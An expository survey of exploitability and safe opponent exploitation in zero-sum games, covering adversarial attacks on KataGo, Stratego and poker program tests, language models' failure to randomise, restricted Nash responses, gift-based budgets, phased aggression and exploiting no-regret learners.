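An adversary that loses to amateurs but wins 47% of its games against KataGo reveals a serious blind spot in KataGo, because a player that weak should win almost no games. Its wins do not show that KataGo falls short of the value, since KataGo won the other 53%. Exploitability and the ability to avoid foolish mistakes are therefore separate, and testers may care about both.

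Each defence worked against the attacks it was trained on. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier adversaries in most games. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions and only 4% when it examined 4,096. The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect the program.

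### Stratego and no-limit poker

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of their program Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human player of Stratego, a board game in which players hide the types of their pieces. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses, with a cash bonus for each win or draw.

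This is a better test than an ordinary match because the opponent was trying to find the program's worst case, but he had only 20 games to do it. Counting draws as half, Ataraxos averaged 0.85 a game against a value of 0.5, so the series gives no lower bound above zero on its exploitability. It gives no upper bound either, because a program can have a strong record against humans and still be exploitable. KataGo's record against humans was at least as impressive before an adversary trained against it learned to beat it.

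No-limit hold'em allows bets of almost any size, so computing a program's exact worst case is infeasible. Instead, testers often use local best response, a simple opponent that knows the program's strategy. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026) describes the version used to test its poker program. At each decision, the opponent computes the exact probability of every hand the program might hold. It considers only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything, and values each option as if both players would just check afterwards.

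The result is again a lower bound, because a program can do well against this opponent and still lose heavily to one that plans several bets ahead. But the method needs only about 12 processor-hours for each saved version of the program, compared with 120 for a match against Slumbot.

### Language models in zero-sum games

When a language model writes out its strategy as a list of probabilities, a tester can compute the exploitability exactly. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* does this for small payoff tables and uses the result as a training reward. But a model that has to choose an action may not follow the probabilities it would write down.

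*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one task, each model had to choose one action with a stated probability and the other action otherwise. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini, reasoning before they answered, always chose the likelier action, and the other models almost always did. A model that treated the equilibrium strategy of G this way would play row 1 every time and guarantee only 0.25, even if it had been given the exact equilibrium probabilities.

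Foster also had the models play matching pennies. In the version with equal prizes, the row player wins 2 units if the choices match and 1 if they differ, and the column player wins the reverse. The prizes always total 3, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant, and its value to the row player is 1.5. As the row player, Gemma 4 chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. The other models did so at least 96% of the time.

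Foster varied the order of the list, so each action came up about half the time overall and the totals looked like perfect mixing. An opponent who knew the order could limit Gemma 4's payoff to 1 unit a round, a shortfall of 0.5, which is the largest possible in this game.

The models often described the theory correctly. In a sample of replies from games with unequal prizes, Gemma 4 computed the equilibrium probabilities in every reply and then gave reasons for choosing a single action. One reply said that the equilibrium was to flip a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

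A random-number tool helped the models that used it. With the tool, all six models followed stated probabilities closely, with average errors of 1 to 3 percentage points. In matching pennies, Gemma 4 used the tool in 98% of decisions when the prizes were equal but only 7% when the row player's prize for one of the matches was larger.

To estimate what an opponent could gain, Foster split each model's replies into two halves, chose the opponent's best response to one half and measured its payoff against the other. Using the same replies for both steps would make even a perfect player look weak. Over 100 rounds of G, a player using (2/3, 1/3) will usually play row 1 slightly more or less than two thirds of the time, so the column that does better in hindsight would appear to gain about 0.028 a round.

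With the tool available, the opponent gained about 4% to 14% over its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. Its gains against Haiku and Luna were indistinguishable from zero. These are estimates from limited data, and an opponent that had seen more replies could choose better and probably gain more. The averages also include games with unequal prizes. Those games are not zero-sum, so the opponent's gain in them is not the same as the model's shortfall from the value.

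## Earning more than the value at little risk

Strong programs can lose heavily to an opponent that has studied them, and weak players lose to almost anyone. A learner that settles for the game's value gives up most of these winnings. But to collect them, it has to leave its equilibrium strategy, and a good opponent can then exploit it.

Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Over 10,000 rounds, the equilibrium strategy would win nothing on average. Hedge would win at least 2,350 points, but it could lose up to about 150 to a cleverer opponent. Müller and colleagues describe the same choice for every symmetric zero-sum game. Equilibrium play risks nothing and may win nothing, while a no-regret algorithm risks losing an amount of order $\sqrt T$ for a chance to win one of order $T$.

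### Restricted Nash responses

A riskier approach is to model the opponent and play a best response to the model. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, tried this in limit hold'em, typically building each model from 5 million hands of the opponent's play. The best responses did very well against the programs they were built to beat and badly against most others.

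Their remedy, the restricted Nash response, allows for the model being wrong. The learner assumes that the opponent follows the model $\hat q$ with probability $c$ and otherwise does whatever hurts the learner most. It then solves

$$\max_p \Big[\, c\; p^\top A\, \hat q \;+\; (1-c)\,\min_q\, p^\top A q \,\Big].$$

With $c = 0$ the solution is an equilibrium strategy, and with $c = 1$ it is a best response to the model. For any $c$ above 0, no strategy at least as safe as the solution earns more against the model. If one did, it would have a larger first term and a second term at least as large, so the solution would not be the maximum.

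Suppose the model in G is (0.8, 0.2). Starting from 2/3, each 0.1 the learner adds to its probability of row 1 gains 0.045 a round if the model is right and loses 0.075 if the opponent plays the most damaging column. The change is worthwhile if $0.045c > 0.075(1-c)$, that is, if $c$ is above 0.625. In that case the learner should play row 1 every time. If $c$ is below 0.625, it should keep the probability at 2/3.

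Larger games usually leave more room for compromise between exploiting the opponent and staying safe, because some of the opponent's mistakes can be exploited at much less risk than others. In the hold'em experiments, Johanson and colleagues chose $c$ for each opponent so that the exploitability of the response was about 100 thousandths of a big blind per hand. They measured this in the simplified version of the game that they solved, so exploitability in the full game may differ. The table gives winnings in the same units against four of the seven programs they targeted, and its averages cover all seven plus a near-equilibrium program.

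| Target program | Best response, against the target | Best response, average | Restricted response, against the target | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The near-equilibrium program averaged 56 and lost to none of the others. The restricted responses did about as well on average and won much more from their targets. Johanson and colleagues built an adaptive player that switched between four restricted responses based on their results. It won more than the near-equilibrium program against two competition entrants it had never played, while a similar player using best responses did poorly against them.

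### Limiting the loss per round

A restricted response's profit depends on how accurate its model is, and a learner that builds the model during the match starts with very little data. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, therefore separate the model from the safety check. Their program counts the opponent's actions in each type of situation and treats a habit as real only when the count is clearly incompatible with equilibrium play. It computes restricted responses for several values of $c$. Before using one, it calculates that response's exact exploitability and rejects the response if the result is above a fixed limit. A wrong model can then reduce the program's winnings but cannot make it lose more on average than the limit allows.

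They tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a poker game small enough for exact calculation, with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. Against 24 flawed opponents, it was winning 0.209 chips a hand more than the value by the end of 800-hand matches. A perfect best response would have won 1.169. A rival method that used the same model but played a best response to it half the time won slightly more, 0.227 a hand. However, its exploitability reached 2.04, because a best response to a nearly correct opponent can itself be an extreme strategy.

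In another test, the opponent made mistakes until the program had adapted to them, then played the best reply to the program's new strategy. The program lost 0.009 chips a hand over the whole match, compared with 1.25 without the limit.

The program was slow to depart from equilibrium when the opponent's mistakes were small and spread over many situations. It did so against only 1 of 12 such opponents in 800 hands, and against 7 of 12 in 5,000. The limit on its losses applies to each hand separately. At 0.15 chips a hand, the program may lose up to 120 chips over 800 hands and 750 over 5,000, so its worst-case Nash regret grows in proportion to the length of the match.

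### Staking only what the opponent has given away

In 2015, Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed how a learner can exploit an opponent without risking any Nash regret. The learner must know the payoff table and see the opponent's actions. It keeps a budget $k_t$, which starts at zero, and in round $t$ it may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. If the opponent plays column $j$, the budget changes to

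$$k_{t+1} = k_t + \sum_i p_t(i)\,A_{ij} - v .$$

The budget cannot become negative, because the learner's strategy earns at least $v - k_t$ against every column. The learner's total expected payoff over $T$ rounds is $Tv$ plus the final budget, so it is at least $Tv$. The update uses the expected payoff of the learner's mixture, not the payoff of the action it drew. If the update used actual payoffs, the learner would risk gains that came only from luck, and it would have no way to recover losses that came from bad luck.

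The budget can begin to grow only if the opponent makes a mistake that equilibrium play profits from, which Ganzfried and Sandholm call a gift. In the version of G with a third column that gives the learner 0.9 in both rows, the learner's budget rises to 0.4 if the opponent plays column 3 once. The learner can then play row 1 every time, because the exploitability of doing so, 0.25, is within the budget. If the opponent then plays columns 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, each play of column 1 adds 0.25 to the budget and each play of column 2 subtracts 0.25. If the opponent began with column 2, the budget would fall to 0.15 and the learner would have to reduce its probability of row 1 to about 0.87. A second play of column 2 would use up the budget, and the learner would return to equilibrium until the next gift.

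Neither G nor rock-paper-scissors has gifts, because the opponent's equilibrium strategy in each game uses every action. The budget therefore stays at zero however badly the opponent plays. Müller and colleagues add that Ganzfried and Sandholm do not prove how much their methods win from a weak opponent in games that do have gifts.

Poker makes an opponent's habits harder to learn because a fold ends the hand without showing the cards. Guo (2026) points out in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that the hands a learner sees at showdown therefore give a misleading picture, however many it sees. The learner can sometimes work out the folds by subtraction. Suppose it makes a certain bet 1,000 times, and the opponent holds a strong hand about half the time. If the learner sees every hand that calls and 300 of them are strong, the opponent must have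 folded about 200 strong hands.

To see every such hand, the learner must stay in until the showdown, which may not be its best play. Guo calculates how often a learner can reach a given decision in this way while keeping its guaranteed payoff above a chosen floor. Under certain conditions, the number of hands needed to measure a habit is inversely proportional to that frequency. In a simulation with an opponent that folded too often in the last betting round, the learner had a certified gain of 0.692 after a million hands, compared with 0.485 for a learner that used only the public betting.

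Safe exploitation also assumes that the learner has an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, and nobody has one for large games such as no-limit hold'em. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) adapts the approach to approximate equilibria. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) requires only that exploiting an opponent not make a program more exploitable than it already was.

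### Phased aggression

Müller and colleagues accept a very small risk, at most one point over the whole match, so that their learner can exploit opponents that never give gifts. They adapt Phased Aggression, a 2008 method by Eyal Even-Dar and others for learners with full feedback, to learners that see only their own payoffs.

The method requires the learner to know an equilibrium strategy $p^*$ from the start. Let payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and let $R$ be an upper bound on the external regret of some no-regret algorithm over the match.

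1. Run the no-regret algorithm, and call its current mixture $\hat p_t$. Play the blend $p_t = \alpha\,\hat p_t + (1-\alpha)\,p^*$, with $\alpha = 1/R$ at first.
2. After each round, estimate what every row would have earned, as Exp3 does, and update $\hat p_t$.
3. Compare the estimated earnings of $p^*$ and of the best single row since the phase began. If the best row leads by more than $2R$, end the phase.
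4. Begin the next phase with $\alpha$ doubled, up to a maximum of 1. Restart the no-regret algorithm and the comparison from scratch.

Within a phase, the no-regret algorithm can fall at most $R$ points behind $p^*$, so the blend can fall at most $\alpha R$ behind, which is 1 point in phase 1, 2 in phase 2, 4 in phase 3, and so on. A phase ends only when the best row is more than $2R$ ahead of $p^*$. The no-regret algorithm is within $R$ of the best row, so by then it is more than $R$ ahead of $p^*$, and the blend has gained at least $\alpha R$. The learner therefore enters phase 4 at least 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 points ahead and can lose at most 8 in that phase. In every phase, the possible loss exceeds the earlier gains by at most 1 point.

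We can work through the method by hand in G, using Hedge and assuming that the learner sees the opponent's mixture after each round. Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge has an external regret of at most 59, so $R = 64$ is a safe choice. Against an opponent that plays (0.8, 0.2), row 1 earns 0.15 a round more than $p^*$, so it leads by $2R = 128$ points after 854 rounds. Each time Hedge restarts, it earns about 30 points less than row 1 because it takes time to settle on that row. The first six phases earn the learner about 1.5, 3, 6, 12, 25 and 49 points more than the value. After 5,124 rounds the learner plays only Hedge, which earns about 700 points more than the value over the remaining rounds.

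Suppose instead that after 6,000 rounds the opponent discovers the learner's mixture and from then on plays the more damaging column in each round. The learner is then about 200 points ahead of the value. It loses about 104 points of that lead over the next 490 rounds, while Hedge shifts its excess weight off row 1, and about 5 more in the rest of the match. It finishes about 90 points ahead.

| Learner | Opponent keeps to (0.8, 0.2) | Opponent turns after 6,000 rounds | Worst possible opponent |
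|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 1 every round | +1,500 | −100 | −2,500 |
| Hedge | +1,470 | −3 | no worse than −59 |
| Phased aggression | +800 | +90 | no worse than −1 |

The figures are points above or below the value after 10,000 rounds. When the opponent turns, Hedge on its own is 870 points ahead, but its preference for row 1 is by then so strong that it needs more than 3,500 rounds to unlearn it. The phased learner had restarted Hedge fewer than 900 rounds earlier, so it recovers much faster.

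### The guarantees under bandit feedback

Müller and colleagues prove two guarantees for a learner that sees only its own payoffs. The learner's expected total is at most 1 point below that of $p^*$, so its Nash regret is at most 1. Its external regret is at most of order $\sqrt T/\delta$, ignoring logarithms, where $\delta$ is the smallest probability that $p^*$ gives to any row. If payoffs run from −1 to 1, as in rock-paper-scissors, the bound on Nash regret is 2 points.

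Maiti and colleagues had asked whether one algorithm could keep both regrets this low when the learner must discover the payoffs and does not start with an equilibrium strategy.

Exploitation is much slower under bandit feedback than in the example above. With two rows, $R$ is $\sqrt{2T\ln 2}/\delta$, or about 353 for 10,000 rounds of G. Row 1 then needs about 4,700 rounds to end a phase, so the no-regret algorithm has a weight of only about 1% by the end of the match. In a match of a million rounds, its weight reaches 100% after roughly 565,000 rounds.

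The guarantee of at most 1 point of risk requires $p^*$ to use every row. Tor Lattimore proved in 2015 that a learner with bandit feedback cannot have constant regret against one particular action without risking regret of order $T$ against another. Suppose $p^*$ always plays row 1, and row 2 is either 0.01 a round better or 0.01 worse against this opponent. If row 2 is worse, the learner can try it only about 100 times before its expected loss reaches 1 point. But telling the two cases apart takes about 10,000 tries, so the learner may never find out that row 2 is better. When $p^*$ uses every row, playing it provides information about all of them without any loss relative to $p^*$.

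If an equilibrium strategy leaves out some rows, the learner can run the method on the rest. The risk is still at most 1 point, but the learner then competes only with the best row it kept. Rows that the equilibrium seldom plays are also a problem, because they yield little data. Müller and colleagues prove that any learner with constant regret against such a $p^*$ can have external regret of at least order $\sqrt{T/\delta}$. This lower bound falls short of their own guarantee by a factor of only about 1.7 in rock-paper-scissors, where $\delta$ is 1/3, but by a factor of 10 when $\delta$ is 0.01.

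They also extended the method to games with several moves and tested it on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each result is an average of five runs. Against an opponent that always bet with the lowest card, equilibrium play won nothing. An ordinary no-regret algorithm lost money before it started to win, while the phased learner broke even at first and then won almost as fast as possible.

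When the opponent played at random in 5% of rounds and followed the equilibrium otherwise, the no-regret algorithm lost money and the phased learner made a profit. When the opponent played at random half the time, the no-regret algorithm eventually overtook the phased learner, which could not use the actions that the equilibrium leaves out. With the settings in the theorem, the first phase could hardly have ended within 1,000 rounds of this game, so the tested version was probably riskier than the one proved safe.

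The promise of large winnings also depends on the opponent not switching to its own equilibrium strategy when it notices that it is losing.

### When the opponent is also a learner

An opponent that runs a no-regret algorithm is much harder to exploit than one with fixed habits. Let $R^C_T$ be the column player's external regret, which is what it lost minus what its best single strategy would have lost. Then

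$$\sum_{t=1}^T p_t^\top A q_t \;=\; \min_q \sum_{t=1}^T p_t^\top A q \;+\; R^C_T \;\le\; Tv + R^C_T .$$

The inequality holds because no mixture, including the row player's average one, can guarantee the row player more than $v$ a round. The row player's winnings above the value are therefore at most its opponent's regret. If the column player in G runs Hedge for 10,000 rounds, the row player can win at most 59 points more than the value of those rounds, even if it knows the algorithm exactly. Against an opponent that always plays (0.8, 0.2), it could win 1,500 points more.

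In *On the Exploitability of FTRL Dynamics*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) ask how much of this regret a row player can collect if they know the payoffs and the opponent's algorithm. The opponent uses an algorithm from a large family that includes Hedge, with a fixed learning rate $\eta$ (in Hedge, $\beta = e^{-\eta}$).

The row player can profit by playing an equilibrium strategy throughout. The opponent begins by trying all its actions and needs time to give up the bad ones. The row player's gain in that time is of order $N/\eta$, where $N$ is the number of bad actions and $\eta$ is the opponent's learning rate. In the version of G with a third column, Hedge tuned for 10,000 rounds has a learning rate of about 0.03 and loses about 14 points while it gives up column 3. In G itself, the row player gains nothing this way, because both columns are best replies to the equilibrium strategy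 (2/3, 1/3).

The row player can also profit by alternating between two strategies that average to its equilibrium strategy. In G, it could play row 1 in odd rounds and (1/3, 2/3) in even rounds. After each odd round, Hedge moves slightly towards column 2, which is the better reply to row 1 but the worse reply to (1/3, 2/3). The next even round moves it back. The row player gains about $\eta/16$ in each pair of rounds, or about 7 points over 10,000 rounds with a well-tuned Hedge. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that in random games this kind of alternation almost always gains on the order of $\eta T$. The constant they can prove is less than $10^{-12}$ for a 10×10 game, so the result shows how the gain grows but not how large it is.

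An agent gains more from waiting when the opponent's learning rate $\eta$ is low, and more from alternation when it is high. With the usual choice of $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, both gains are of order $\sqrt T$, the same order as the opponent's regret bound.

The choice of algorithm also matters. Online gradient descent, another member of the family, stops playing a bad action after a limited time, whereas Hedge only plays it less and less often. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that the minimum loss Hedge must incur to get within a distance $\gamma$ of its best reply grows like $\ln(1/\gamma)$, while the loss for online gradient descent stays bounded. They find similar weaknesses in algorithms with bandit feedback when the learning rate is badly chosen, but nobody has yet worked out how best to exploit a well-tuned one.
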